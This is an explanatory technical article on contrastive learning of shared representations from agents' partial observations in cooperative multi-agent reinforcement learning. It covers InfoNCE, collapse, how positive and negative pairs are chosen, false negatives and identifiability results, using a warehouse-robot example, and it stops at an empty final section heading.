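# Contrastive learning of a shared latent space from agents' local observations in multi-agent reinforcement learning

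## Several agents, one state, different observations

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment changes and returns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) so that it collects more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment. In a cooperative team, all agents receive the same reward, but each usually sees only part of the environment.

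Contrastive learning of a shared latent space trains perception in such a team. A neural network, the encoder, turns each agent's observation into a list of numbers, the latent representation. Observations made at the same moment come from the same situation, so training pulls their representations together and, in most versions, pushes those from different moments apart. If training succeeds, agents that observe the same situation from different places arrive at similar representations without anyone labeling the situation.

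Suppose three robots work in a warehouse. Robots 1 and 2 see the target shelf, from which the team must fetch goods, and a door on the way to it. Robot 3 sees the same door and a blocked aisle. Each robot also reads its own battery level, which the other two cannot see. The door is the only item in all three views. Real systems have much the same structure. For example, *SCALE-COMM* (Abouelyazid and Hammad, 2026) studies warehouse robots that rely on local laser sensing and must agree on routes around blocked aisles and congestion. Sharing a global map would take too much bandwidth in these settings.

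### The Dec-POMDP

The standard mathematical description of a team like this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle .$$

$I$ is the set of agents, here the three robots. $S$ is the set of states, each of which describes the environment completely. In the warehouse, a state specifies which shelf is the target, whether the door is open, which aisle is blocked, where every robot is and how full every battery is. $A_i$ is the set of actions available to agent $i$, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all agents' actions. $R(s,a)$ is the single reward that the whole team receives. $H$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ discounts later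 rewards; most problems need only one of the two.

The set $O_i$ contains the observations that agent $i$ can receive. The observation function $O(a, s', o) = \Pr(o \mid a, s')$ gives the probability that the agents jointly observe $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ after they take the joint action $a$ and arrive in state $s'$. Work on contrastive learning often uses a simpler version without randomness, $o_i = O(s, i)$, in which the state and the observer's identity determine the observation. In the warehouse, agents 1 and 3 each observe part of the same state $s$. $O(s,1)$ consists of the shelf, the door and battery 1, while $O(s,3)$ consists of the door, the blocked aisle and battery 3.

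No agent receives $s$ itself. Each agent's policy maps its own history of observations and actions to its next action. The history matters because a robot that saw the door close and then turned away can still use what it saw. Amato points out that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than those that use the history.

Partial views make the best joint policy very hard to find. Suppose each robot had only five actions and four possible observations, and the task lasted three steps. Each robot could face 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 different observation histories, so it would have 5²¹, or about 5 × 10¹⁴, deterministic policies. The three robots together would have about 10⁴⁴ joint policies. Solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP exactly is NEXP-complete, which essentially means doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas the same problem with a fully visible state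 takes polynomial time in the number of states and joint actions.

### Training together, acting apart

Teams often learn in a simulator or laboratory, where designers can record everything. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm may therefore use all observations, all actions and the true state during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own information. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea through the planning literature to the team decision theory of the 1950s, and notes that nobody seems to have defined it formally.

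QMIX, described in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan et al., 2020), is a familiar example. Each robot has a network that reads its own history and outputs a value for every action, roughly an estimate of the reward that will follow. A mixing network combines the values of the three chosen actions into a single estimate for the team, $Q_{tot}$, using weights that another small network computes from the true state. Training updates all the networks together to reduce the difference between $Q_{tot}$ and the reward the team received plus the discounted estimate for the next step.

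QMIX keeps the mixing weights at or above zero, so a rise in one robot's value can never lower $Q_{tot}$. The three robots therefore maximise $Q_{tot}$ when each picks the action it values most. With five actions each, this replaces one search over 125 combinations with three searches over five actions. After training, the mixing network is no longer needed, and each robot keeps only its own network. Because of the restriction on the weights, QMIX cannot correctly represent tasks in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment, as when two robots must avoid entering a narrow door together.

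The state thus shapes the robots' networks only during training. In *Consensus Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) see it as a general flaw that agents have a common signal while they learn but not when they act. No term in the QMIX loss requires robot 1 and robot 3 to represent the same closed door in the same way, though they may learn to do so if that raises the reward.

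### From altered images to different observers

Contrastive learning supplies such a term. Its best-known use is training image encoders without labels, as in *SimCLR*, the method of *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). SimCLR randomly alters each photograph twice, for instance by cropping it and shifting its colours. These alterations are called augmentations, and the two altered copies form a positive pair. The other images in the batch serve as negatives. Training adjusts the encoder until, given one copy, it can identify the other among all the candidates. The encoder has to retain whatever survives the alterations, such as the fact that the photograph shows a dog, and can discard what does not, such as the exact tint.

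This selectivity is useful for control. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes a good representation as one that keeps what a decision depends on and filters out the rest. For example, a self-driving car needs the positions of other vehicles but can ignore the colour of the buildings.

A team of agents already observes several versions of each state, so nobody needs to create altered copies. Xu and colleagues explicitly treat the state as the original photograph, the observation function as the augmentation, and the agents' local observations as the altered copies. Robot 1's view and robot 3's view at noon form a positive pair, just as two crops of one picture do.

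The analogy between image augmentations and agents' observations is loose. A designer chooses augmentations so that both copies still show the same object, but in the warehouse, what two views have in common depends on the robots' sensors and positions. Robots 1 and 2 share a great deal, robots 1 and 3 share only the door, and a fourth robot at the loading dock might share nothing with the others. Lo, Foerster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, concede that two agents' observations may not overlap, though they reply that two image augmentations may not overlap either and that the objective generally still works. The reply is fair, but a designer can enlarge two crops that have too little in common, and a robot's field of view is harder to change.

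### The InfoNCE loss

The standard contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It turns the matter into a multiple-choice question. Let $z$ be the encoding of robot 1's observation (the anchor) and $z^+$ the encoding of robot 2's observation at the same moment. Put $z^+$ into a list of $N$ candidates $z_1, \dots, z_N$, of which the other $N-1$ are negatives, for example encodings of what robot 2 saw on other occasions. The loss for this anchor is

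$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_k)/\tau)} .$$

Here sim is a similarity score, usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1. The fraction is the probability that the encoder assigns to the correct answer, and the loss is small when it is close to one. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect this probability. The original paper used a learned product of the two vectors as its score, and cosine similarity with a temperature became common later.

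Take four candidates with similarities 0.8 for the true partner and 0.2, 0 and −0.1 for the negatives, and a temperature of 0.5.

| Candidate | Similarity | Divided by 0.5 | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 2, same moment | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.95 | 0.60 |
| Negative A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.18 |
| Negative B | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Negative C | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

The exponentials add up to 8.26, so the correct candidate receives 4.95/8.26 = 0.60, and the loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. Guessing uniformly among the four candidates would give a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Each gradient step raises the similarity of the true pair and lowers the other three in proportion to their probabilities in the last column, so it lowers negative A, which most resembles the anchor, the most. At a temperature of 0.1, the value that Lo and colleagues use, the same four similarities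 give a loss of only 0.003, which leaves almost nothing to learn from this example.

InfoNCE also has a connection to mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. It is zero when the two are independent. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that

$$I \ge \log N - L,$$

where $L$ is now the expected loss over many draws. If 0.51 were that average, the bound would be 1.386 − 0.512 = 0.874 nats, or 1.26 bits. The same formula contains a ceiling. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the bound cannot exceed $\log N$. Suppose the target shelf is one of eight equally likely shelves and the door, independently, is open half of the time. Robots 1 and 2 then have 3 + 1 = 4 bits in common, and a test with four candidates can certify at most 2 of them, however good the encoder.

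Papers often describe contrastive training as maximising mutual information, but recent evidence goes against this description. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE's lower bound on mutual information stays loose even when its ceiling is at least as high as the true value. If the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE can reach at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64, and no finite number of candidates closes the gap. The paper also corrects the loss by adding the possibility that none of the candidates is the true partner. The corrected loss estimates mutual information much more accurately, but image representations trained with it did no better on later tasks.

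They explain that the useful thing the encoder learns is the ratio of how often two observations occur together to how often they would by chance. When robots 1 and 2 both see shelf 5 and an open door, that ratio is 16 under the assumptions above. InfoNCE recovers the ratio only up to a factor that may differ between anchors. A low loss is therefore poor evidence of how much two agents know in common, although it is good evidence that the encoder can pick out the partner from the candidates it was given.

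### Collapse

An encoder could trivially satisfy the pull between positives by giving every input the same encoding. Robots 1, 2 and 3 would then always have the same representation, but it would also be the same whether the door was open or closed. This failure is called collapse. *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) defines it as mapping all inputs to a constant, and *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) describes it as distinct inputs becoming indistinguishable.

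Negatives penalize collapse. If all encodings are identical, all four similarities in the worked example equal 1, each candidate gets a probability of one quarter, and the loss rises from 0.51 to 1.39. The mutual-information bound correctly drops to zero.

Other techniques besides negatives can prevent collapse. *ViTAMINS* (2026) lists several, including networks with deliberately unequal halves, a second encoder that follows the first as a slow-moving average, and penalties on correlated features. Some multi-agent methods use such techniques instead, so "contrastive" in this literature sometimes covers methods that have no negatives. For example, Xu and colleagues' COLA trains agents to infer the same discrete label and prevents collapse by re-centring the output of a slow-moving copy of the network.

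### From two cameras to a team

*Time-Contrastive Networks* (Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues, 2017) used simultaneous views as positives before InfoNCE was introduced. The goal was for robots to imitate people from video, which requires recognising the same action from any angle. Two people with smartphones filmed a task such as pouring a drink, one from a fixed position and the other while moving around. Frames from the two cameras at the same instant formed the positive pair. The negative was a frame from a slightly different time in the anchor's recording, and it often looked more like the anchor than the positive did.

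The loss was a simpler relative of InfoNCE, the triplet loss, which handles one negative at a time:

$$\lVert f(x^a) - f(x^p)\rVert^2 + \alpha < \lVert f(x^a) - f(x^n)\rVert^2 .$$

The anchor $x^a$ must lie closer to the positive $x^p$ than to the negative $x^n$, by at least a margin $\alpha$. The encoder learned to ignore angle, lighting, background and blur because these differed between the two cameras. It had to represent the pose of the hands and the amount of liquid in the cup because these were the main differences between neighbouring moments. Most of the later method is the same, with two robots in place of the cameras and a warehouse shift in place of the recording. The remaining difference is that the cameras were deliberately pointed at the same scene, whereas agents in a team go where their work takes them.

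Contrastive learning reached multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2022. In March, *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (Lo and Sengupta, 2022) introduced CACL, which treats the messages agents send each other as incomplete views of the environment state and aligns them with a contrastive loss. COLA followed in June. Lo and Sengupta had already formulated their problem as a Dec-POMDP, although Xu and colleagues believed COLA was the first use of contrastive learning in one. *CCKS* (2026) now calls contrastive learning a prominent paradigm in the field. Abouelyazid and Hammad apply it to warehouse robots, training with an InfoNCE loss across agents so that messages from robots that perceive the same blocked aisle end up close together.

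## Which observations are paired as the same state

Contrastive training uses a rule that labels some pairs of observations positive and others negative, not the state itself, and the encoder learns whatever features distinguish the two groups. If every positive pair comes from one shift in one warehouse and every negative comes from a different warehouse, the floor plan alone identifies the right partner. The loss then doesn't train the encoder to represent things that change during the shift, such as whether a door is open. If the negatives come from other moments of the same shift, the floor plan no longer helps, and the encoder has to represent those changes.

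### What counts as a positive

In COLA, Xu and colleagues pair each agent's observation with every other agent's observation from the same time step, even when the two look very different. Three agents give six ordered pairs. Because agents move, a single observation may show much of the shared situation at one step and little at the next. Xu and colleagues therefore tried giving the encoder each agent's recurrent memory of its observations so far, which worked slightly better than the latest observation alone on a benchmark of small battles in the video game StarCraft II.

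*Hierarchical Consensus-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Cooperation Tasks* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) keeps this pairing and adds a second one between short histories. Each history is a stack of one robot's observations from spaced time steps, and stacks from different robots form the positive pairs. When time steps are short, successive observations may barely differ, whereas a spaced stack shows how fast the other robots are moving.

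CACL, the method of Lo and colleagues, widens the set of positives instead. The positives for a message are all other messages that any agent sent within a window of time steps in the same trajectory (the record of one episode). Write $u_{i,t}$ for the message of agent $i$ at time $t$. Its positives are

$$P_{i,t} = \{\, u_{j,s} : |s-t| \le w,\ (j,s) \ne (i,t) \,\},$$

where $j$ runs over all agents and $s$ over the steps of the same trajectory. With $w = 5$ the window covers 11 steps, so three robots give 3 × 11 − 1 = 32 positives. Elsewhere, however, Lo and colleagues write of $w$ steps with one message per agent, and they call the version without a window "size 1". On that reading, a window of size 5 covers five steps and gives only 3 × 5 − 1 = 14 positives. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose.

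With several positives, the loss becomes an average of InfoNCE terms, one for each:

$$\ell_{i,t} = -\frac{1}{|P_{i,t}|}\sum_{p \in P_{i,t}} \log \frac{e^{\,u_{i,t}\cdot p/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in K} e^{\,u_{i,t}\cdot k/\tau}} .$$

Here $K$ is the set of candidates and $\tau$ is again the temperature. The positives now have to share the probability. With 32 of them, the loss is lowest when each has probability 1/32, so it cannot fall below ln 32, about 3.47. A loss close to that minimum is nearly perfect here, although it would be very poor in the four-candidate example of the previous section.

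*X-Ego* (Wang, Hans and Ustun, 2025) aligns first-person video recordings of professional players of Counter-Strike 2, a shooting game between teams of five. It treats teammates' clips of the same five seconds of a round as positives. Each clip contributes 20 frames and yields one vector, so each input covers a stretch of time, as in the stacks of Feng and colleagues.

*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) uses the strictest rule. In it, a student policy with limited observations learns to copy a better-informed teacher. Only the teacher's and the student's observations of the same step form a positive pair. Training pushes apart all other pairs in the batch, including those that match a step with the one just before or after it.

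Pairs that do not represent the same state produce a different kind of representation. *R3DM* (2025) groups agents by their histories of observations and actions, then treats agents in the same group as positives and agents in different groups as negatives. Two robots at the same door at the same moment become negatives if one has been hauling goods and the other scouting, so the encoder learns roles. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) pairs one agent's observation and action with a goal that the whole team later reached, and uses random team goals as negatives. The similarity score estimates how well the action serves the team's goal. Abouelyazid and Hammad supplement the alignment across robots with a term that pairs each message with the same robot's encoding some steps later, so that messages also carry information about future developments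 such as congestion.

### What the negatives teach

Lo and colleagues write that they take negatives from other trajectories to guarantee that they are dissimilar, but in their formula $K$ contains every other message in the batch. A batch of ten recorded shifts, each with three robots and 100 steps, has 3,000 messages. For a message from the middle of a shift, 32 of the others are positives and 2,700 come from other shifts. The remaining 267 come from the same shift but lie outside the window, and the formula pushes them away too.

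Those 267 messages may matter a great deal. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens without negatives from the same attempt. One of its tests used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a maze, with different walls in every puzzle. Positives were two states from one attempt, and all negatives came from other puzzles. The encoder soon identified the right partner almost every time by matching the walls. It gave all states from one attempt nearly the same encoding, and distances between encodings correlated poorly with the number of moves between states.

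They fixed this by drawing more than one positive pair from each trajectory into a batch, so that some negatives share the walls with the anchor. In the idealised version all negatives share them. If $X$ is a state, $X_+$ its partner and $C$ the fixed context, here the walls, the objective is then a lower bound on

$$I(X; X_+ \mid C) = I(X; X_+) - I(X_+; C),$$

provided that each state fully reveals its own context. The first term on the right is the quantity that ordinary contrastive training is supposed to raise, and the second removes whatever the partner reveals about the walls.

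The fix also helped where nothing is strictly constant. On the Rubik's Cube, a solver that always moved to the neighbouring state whose encoding was closest to the goal's needed 449 moves on average with the new negatives and 1,830 without them. Using two pairs per trajectory improved results in every puzzle tested, but using more than two often made them worse, as did using only negatives from the same trajectory.

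CACL's formula is a sound way to get negatives from the same trajectory because every message is also an anchor with its own positives. Ziarko and colleagues tried adding extra states from the same trajectory that served only as negatives, and this mostly failed. They suggest that such states drift away without limit because no positive holds them in place. Their evidence comes from puzzles with a single player who sees the whole board, so it applies to teams only by analogy. It still favours CACL's formula over the accompanying description, because a loss with negatives only from other trajectories could be nearly perfect if the messages encoded only the floor plan.

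Wang and colleagues use a wider range of negatives: the same team at other times, the opposing team, and other rounds or matches. Two opponents who face each other in a corridor are in the same state of the game, but training still pushes their clips apart. The shared space therefore represents one team's situation, not the state as a Dec-POMDP defines it. They name alignment across both teams as future work.

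Negatives also far outnumber positives in such a batch. The loss in X-Ego classifies each pair separately as positive or negative, so the many negatives can outweigh the few positives early in training. Wang and colleagues therefore started training from log-odds of −3, roughly a 5% chance that any given pair is positive. With one of the video encoders, a model trained this way identified the exact set of places the team occupied in 17.0% of cases, compared with 13.9% when training started from even odds.

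| Method | Positives for one item | Items pushed away |
|---|---|---|
| COLA, Xu and colleagues | Other agents' observations at the same step | None |
| CACL, Lo and colleagues | All agents' messages within the window | All other messages in the batch, by the formula |
| X-Ego, Wang and colleagues | Teammates' clips of the same five seconds | Other times, opponents, other rounds |
| Teacher and student, Mammadov and colleagues | The other's observation at the same step | Everything else in the batch |

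### False negatives

A false negative is a pair of observations that training pushes apart although both show the same state. Suppose the three robots wait for 20 steps in front of a closed door and nothing changes. If only observations from the same step count as positives, training treats the seventh and eighth steps as different states.

If negative A in the previous section's worked example is replaced with robot 2's observation one step later, which is identical to the true partner, its similarity to the anchor is also 0.8. The probability of the correct candidate falls from 0.60 to 0.42, and the loss rises from 0.51 to 0.86. No encoder can bring the loss below ln 2, about 0.69, because the two inputs are identical. If they differ in a trivial detail that robot 1 can also see, such as a clock on the wall, the encoder can lower the loss by representing the clock.

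*A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists two harms of this kind in image training: the encoder discards meaningful information, and the added noise slows convergence. Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this problem because its data come from the agent's own behaviour. In *MInCo*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a simulated cheetah learning to run. Early in training its policy is nearly random, and it may stay stuck in one posture for several steps, producing indistinguishable images that standard contrastive methods treat as negatives. Sun and colleagues described the problem as under-explored and unsolved in contrastive reinforcement learning.

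One method uses no negatives. Its loss pulls together two slightly shifted copies of the same image and avoids collapse by letting the gradient flow through only one of the two branches. The resulting agent outperformed its rivals on most tasks when distracting videos played behind the simulated robots. On one running task it scored 601, against 470 for the strongest earlier method in that comparison. None of the six rival methods trains with InfoNCE, and the ablations remove the contrastive term without replacing it with InfoNCE, so the results support the method as a whole but don't show how much false negatives had hurt performance.

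The survey describes less drastic methods from work on images, which remove suspected false negatives from the batch, turn them into positives, or give them less weight in the loss. *GloFND*, from *Discovering Global False Negatives On the Fly for Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), removes them. For each anchor, it learns a similarity threshold that marks off the most similar fraction of the entire dataset, and filters out the negatives above it. This improved existing contrastive methods with little extra computation.

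This approach would have two problems with a team of robots. First, it uses the same fraction for every anchor, although an observation from a long wait has many duplicates and one from the moment a door closes has hardly any. Second, high similarity is ambiguous, because two views that differ only in whether the door is open also look alike, and the robots need to tell them apart. Echchahed and Castro note that learning stalls when negatives are too easy and suffers when they are too hard, and a filter based on similarity will remove useful hard negatives along with the false ones.

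The same ambiguity arises in X-Ego when players are blinded. When a flash grenade turns several teammates' screens white at once, Wang and colleagues argue that aligning these clips teaches the encoder about the team's position and the opponents' likely location. But the encoder processes each player's clip separately, and the loss pushes apart white screens from different rounds even though they look much the same.

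Sometimes labels in the data identify the duplicates. In *PRTS* (2026), each trajectory's goal is a written instruction, and many trajectories in a batch share the same one. The usual loss would treat a matching instruction as a negative because it belongs to another sample. *PRTS* counts all samples with the same instruction as positives and lists each distinct instruction only once among the candidates. It also weights the positives by their distance in time from the completion of the task. CACL's window also turns probable duplicates into positives, but it has no labels and relies on closeness in time instead.

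### False positives

That substitute fails when the state changes suddenly. Suppose the warehouse door slams shut between two steps, and the anchor is a message from the last step at which it was open. With $w = 5$ and three robots, 17 of the anchor's 32 positives come from steps with an open door and 15 from steps with a closed one, and the loss pulls all of them towards the anchor. Messages from the five steps on either side of the change have positives from both sides, so open-door and closed-door messages become harder to tell apart just when the robots need to reroute.

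Observations from the same step can also form false pairs. When an agent dies in the StarCraft II benchmark, the simulator fills its observation with zeros from then on. Xu and colleagues exclude these observations when they train the encoder, because they no longer reflect the state. Otherwise, the same all-zero input would be a positive partner for the survivors' observations at every step after a death, in every battle. Since that input has only one encoding, the loss would pull the encodings of all those different situations towards it. Excluding these observations does little harm, since dead agents make no more decisions.

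Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using only clips in which all ten players are alive, a choice they made for simplicity. The training data therefore excludes the end of each round, when one or two survivors must work out where everyone else is.

### How wide the window should be

Lo and colleagues tested the window on Predator-Prey, a game in which four agents that cannot see each other must surround two moving prey on a small grid. CACL performed poorly without a window. A version with just one positive per message earned a reward of 1.36 ± 9.46. Capturing both prey earns 20 points before penalties, so this average is low and its spread is large. They tried several window sizes and used the best one, size 5, in all three of their environments.

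The window may have mattered because agents on a 7 × 7 grid move at most one cell per step, so neighbouring steps are often near-duplicates, and without a window they stay in the denominator as negatives. But dropping the window also cuts the number of positives per message to three, and the poor result with a single positive shows that the number alone may matter. The ablation does not separate the two explanations. A cleaner test would remove neighbouring steps from the denominator without making them positives. COLA, which pairs only simultaneous observations, does well without a window, and it has no negatives that could push neighbouring steps apart.

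Mammadov and colleagues argue against treating neighbouring steps as positives, because doing so makes their encodings more alike and the policy can then no longer respond to small differences between them. Time-Contrastive Networks used neighbouring frames as negatives for the same reason. The ablations by Mammadov and colleagues vary other parts of the loss, so they don't test this choice.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the methods use their encodings differently. In the teacher-student method, the encoding is the policy's only input, so the policy cannot use any detail the encoding loses. In CACL, the contrastive loss shapes only the messages, and each agent also acts on its own observation. A message that does not distinguish between five steps can still convey roughly where the goal is, while the teammate receiving it uses its own observation to choose its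 next move.

A fixed window also cuts off abruptly. With $w = 5$, a message from five steps away counts fully as a positive, while one from six steps away is a negative. Weights that decline gradually with distance in time, similar to those in *PRTS*, would make the cutoff less abrupt, although *PRTS* measures distance to the end of a task, not between two agents' observations.

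## What the objective keeps and what it discards

The choice of pairs determines what the encoder must ignore. If two robots' observations at the same step form a positive pair, training makes their encodings similar, so the encoding becomes largely invariant to which robot is observing and where it stands. CACL also counts messages up to five steps apart as positives, which adds invariance to the exact time step.

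An encoding that is the same for all three robots cannot contain information that only one of them observes, such as robot 1's battery level. This alone does not guarantee that the encoding retains everything the robots share, because a constant encoding is also the same for all three. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* that the learned encoding retains all the shared information and nothing else, under idealised conditions that a team of learning agents only partly meets.

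### The idealised loss

Their model describes the world by hidden variables $z = (z_1, \dots, z_N)$, which may depend on one another, and by several simultaneous views. View $k$ shows only the variables in a subset $S_k$, mixed by a function of its own:

$$x_k = f_k(z_{S_k}) .$$

The mixing may scramble the variables beyond recognition, as a camera turns the height of a door into thousands of pixels. It must be smooth and reversible, however, so that each view determines its own variables exactly. In the warehouse, $S_1$ consists of the shelf, the door and battery 1, $S_2$ of the shelf, the door and battery 2, and $S_3$ of the door, the blocked aisle and battery 3. The shared variables of a set $V$ of views are the intersection

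$$C = \bigcap_{k \in V} S_k ,$$

and everything else in a view is private with respect to that set.

Each view has its own encoder $g_k$, which outputs as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are shared variables. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k<k'} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_k(x_k) - g_{k'}(x_{k'}) \rVert \;-\; \sum_{k} H(g_k(x_k)) .$$

The first term is the average distance between the encodings of simultaneous views. In the second term, $H$ is differential entropy, which measures how evenly the encodings spread over the available range. It is zero if they fill the range uniformly, negative if they bunch together, and minus infinity if they all fall on one point.

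InfoNCE has the same two parts, a numerator that pulls positives together and a denominator that spreads the encodings out. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) note in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that, with a temperature of 1 and a similarity based on squared distance, InfoNCE behaves like alignment minus entropy as the number of negatives grows. The theorem therefore describes a limit that real training only approximates.

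Suppose the warehouse door is a shutter, and its height and the charge of each battery are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Robots 1 and 3 share only the door, so each encoder outputs one number.

| Robot 1's encoding | Robot 3's encoding | Average distance | Sum of entropies | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door height | Door height | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the door height | Half the door height | 0 | −1.39 | 1.39 |
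| A constant | A constant | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |
| Charge of battery 1 | Door height | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

The entropy term rules out the constant, which is the collapse described earlier, and the distance term rules out the battery.

### Why the minimum contains the shared variables and no others

According to the theorem, any encoders that minimise this loss block-identify the shared variables, meaning that $g_k(x_k) = h_k(z_C)$ for some smooth, invertible function $h_k$. Inverting $h_k$ recovers all the shared variables from the encoding, which contains no other information. "Block" means that the theorem guarantees recovery of the shared variables only as a group. If shelf position and door height are both shared, the two numbers in the encoding may be any invertible mixture of them.

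The first of the proof's three steps shows that the loss can reach zero, its lowest possible value. An ideal encoder undoes the mixing, discards the private variables, and replaces each shared variable with its percentile given the shared variables before it. Percentiles are uniformly distributed, so the entropies are zero. Both views yield the same percentiles, so the distances are also zero.

The second step shows that the encodings cannot depend on private variables. A loss of zero requires the encodings to agree in practically every situation. Suppose robot 1's encoding changed, even slightly, with the charge of battery 1. If the door stayed fixed and the charge varied a little, robot 1's encoding would change but robot 3's would not, because robot 3 does not observe battery 1. The two encodings would therefore differ over a whole range of charges. Under the model's assumptions, practically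 every combination of values has positive probability, so this range does too, and the average distance would be above zero.

At this point the encoding depends only on the shared variables, but it might still give the same output for different values of them. The third step rules this out with the entropy term, which requires each encoding to be uniform over its range. An earlier mathematical result shows that, under these conditions, a smooth function that turns the distribution of the shared variables into a uniform one must be one-to-one.

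Yao and colleagues tested the result on synthetic data with six hidden variables and four views. They predicted each hidden variable from the learned encodings and reported R², the share of its variance that the prediction explains. When the variables were independent, R² was about 1 for the shared ones and about 0 for the private ones. When the variables influenced each other, the private ones became partly predictable. But a regression from the true values of the two variables common to all four views predicted the other four about as well, with R² between 0.32 and 0.71, so the predictability came from the shared variables and not from private information in the encoding. Similarly, a probe that predicts battery 1 from an aligned encoding may be relying only on the tendency of batteries to be low when the door is shut.

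### The shared block shrinks as the team grows

Aligning robots 1 and 2 keeps the shelf and the door and drops both batteries. Aligning all three robots keeps only the door, because robot 3 cannot see the shelf and the others cannot see the blocked aisle. In the earlier example, adding robot 3 reduces the shared information from 4 bits to 1. Adding a robot can never increase the information that all the robots share, and adding a fourth with nothing in common with the others reduces it to zero.

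Splitting the loss into pairs still removes the shelf from the encodings if each robot uses the same vector in every pair. Robot 1's encoding must then equal both robot 2's and robot 3's, so all three are equal.

InfoNCE is less strict because it usually scores pairs by a product of their vectors instead of a distance. Suppose robots 1 and 2 use half of their vectors to represent the shelf and half to represent the door, while robot 3 leaves the shelf half at zero. If the codes for open and closed are orthogonal, the cosine similarity between robots 1 and 3 is 0.71 when they see the same door state and 0 when they don't. Robot 3's vector can still be matched to the right one from robot 1, so robots 1 and 2 can keep the shelf in their vectors. In the theorem's loss, the distance for the same matched pair would be about 0.77, and training would reduce it by removing the shelf.

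InfoNCE also does nothing to remove information private to one view, according to a proof by Almudévar and colleagues reported in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of information theory in learning from several kinds of data. *Factorized Contrastive Learning* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of this information remains, using synthetic data in which each view mixed a shared and a private source of the same dimension. The first view's encoder, trained with the ordinary contrastive objective, retained about 12.6 bits of the shared source and 4.5 bits of the private one.

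A designer who wants the rest gone can add a penalty. For an encoding $Z_1$ of robot 1's view $X_1$, the objective that Wen and colleagues report from the same work is to maximise

$$I(Z_1; X_3) - \lambda\, I(Z_1; X_1) ,$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Take an encoding that contains the door (1 bit) and a battery reading with eight levels (3 bits). Without the penalty it scores 1, the same as the door alone. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it scores 0.6 and the door alone 0.9.

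### Recovering each group's block with one encoder

The first theorem needs a new set of encoders for every group of robots, since each group shares different variables. Ten robots form 1,013 groups of two or more, so one encoder per robot in each group would mean 5,110 networks. The second theorem of Yao and colleagues requires only one encoder per robot. The encoder $r_k$ outputs one number for every variable in robot $k$'s view, including private ones. For each group $i$ that includes robot $k$, a selector $\phi^{(i,k)}$, a list of zeros and ones, picks the entries that the group should agree on, and the alignment term compares only those entries.

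| Group | Shared block | Robot 1's selector for (shelf, door, battery 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Shelf, door | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | Door | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 and 3 | Door | None |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Door | 0, 1, 0 |

Selectors full of zeros would align perfectly, so the theorem requires the solution with the most ones among all those that minimise the loss. In the warehouse, that solution has 11 ones, counted over all robots and groups. A twelfth would select a variable that some member of the group cannot see, which would raise the alignment term above zero.

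Maximizing the entropy of the vectors directly would push them toward a uniform distribution over the unit cube, where their entries are independent, but the shelf and the door may be correlated in reality. The method therefore passes each vector through another function and measures the entropy of the output. This still forces the encoder to be reversible but lets the vector's entries depend on one another.

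If the shelf is independent of the door, we can also isolate the shelf by removing robots 1 and 3's block from robots 1 and 2's block. The theory no longer guarantees this if managers close the door whenever the order is for shelf 8, because the shelf and door are then dependent.

So no team has to lose information about the shelf when robot 3 joins, provided that someone can find the selectors. Finding them is hard in practice. Yao and colleagues call the search highly non-convex and suggest treating the sizes of the shared blocks as settings to tune. In their main experiment with images and text, they supplied the correct selections.

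### Where a team breaks the assumptions

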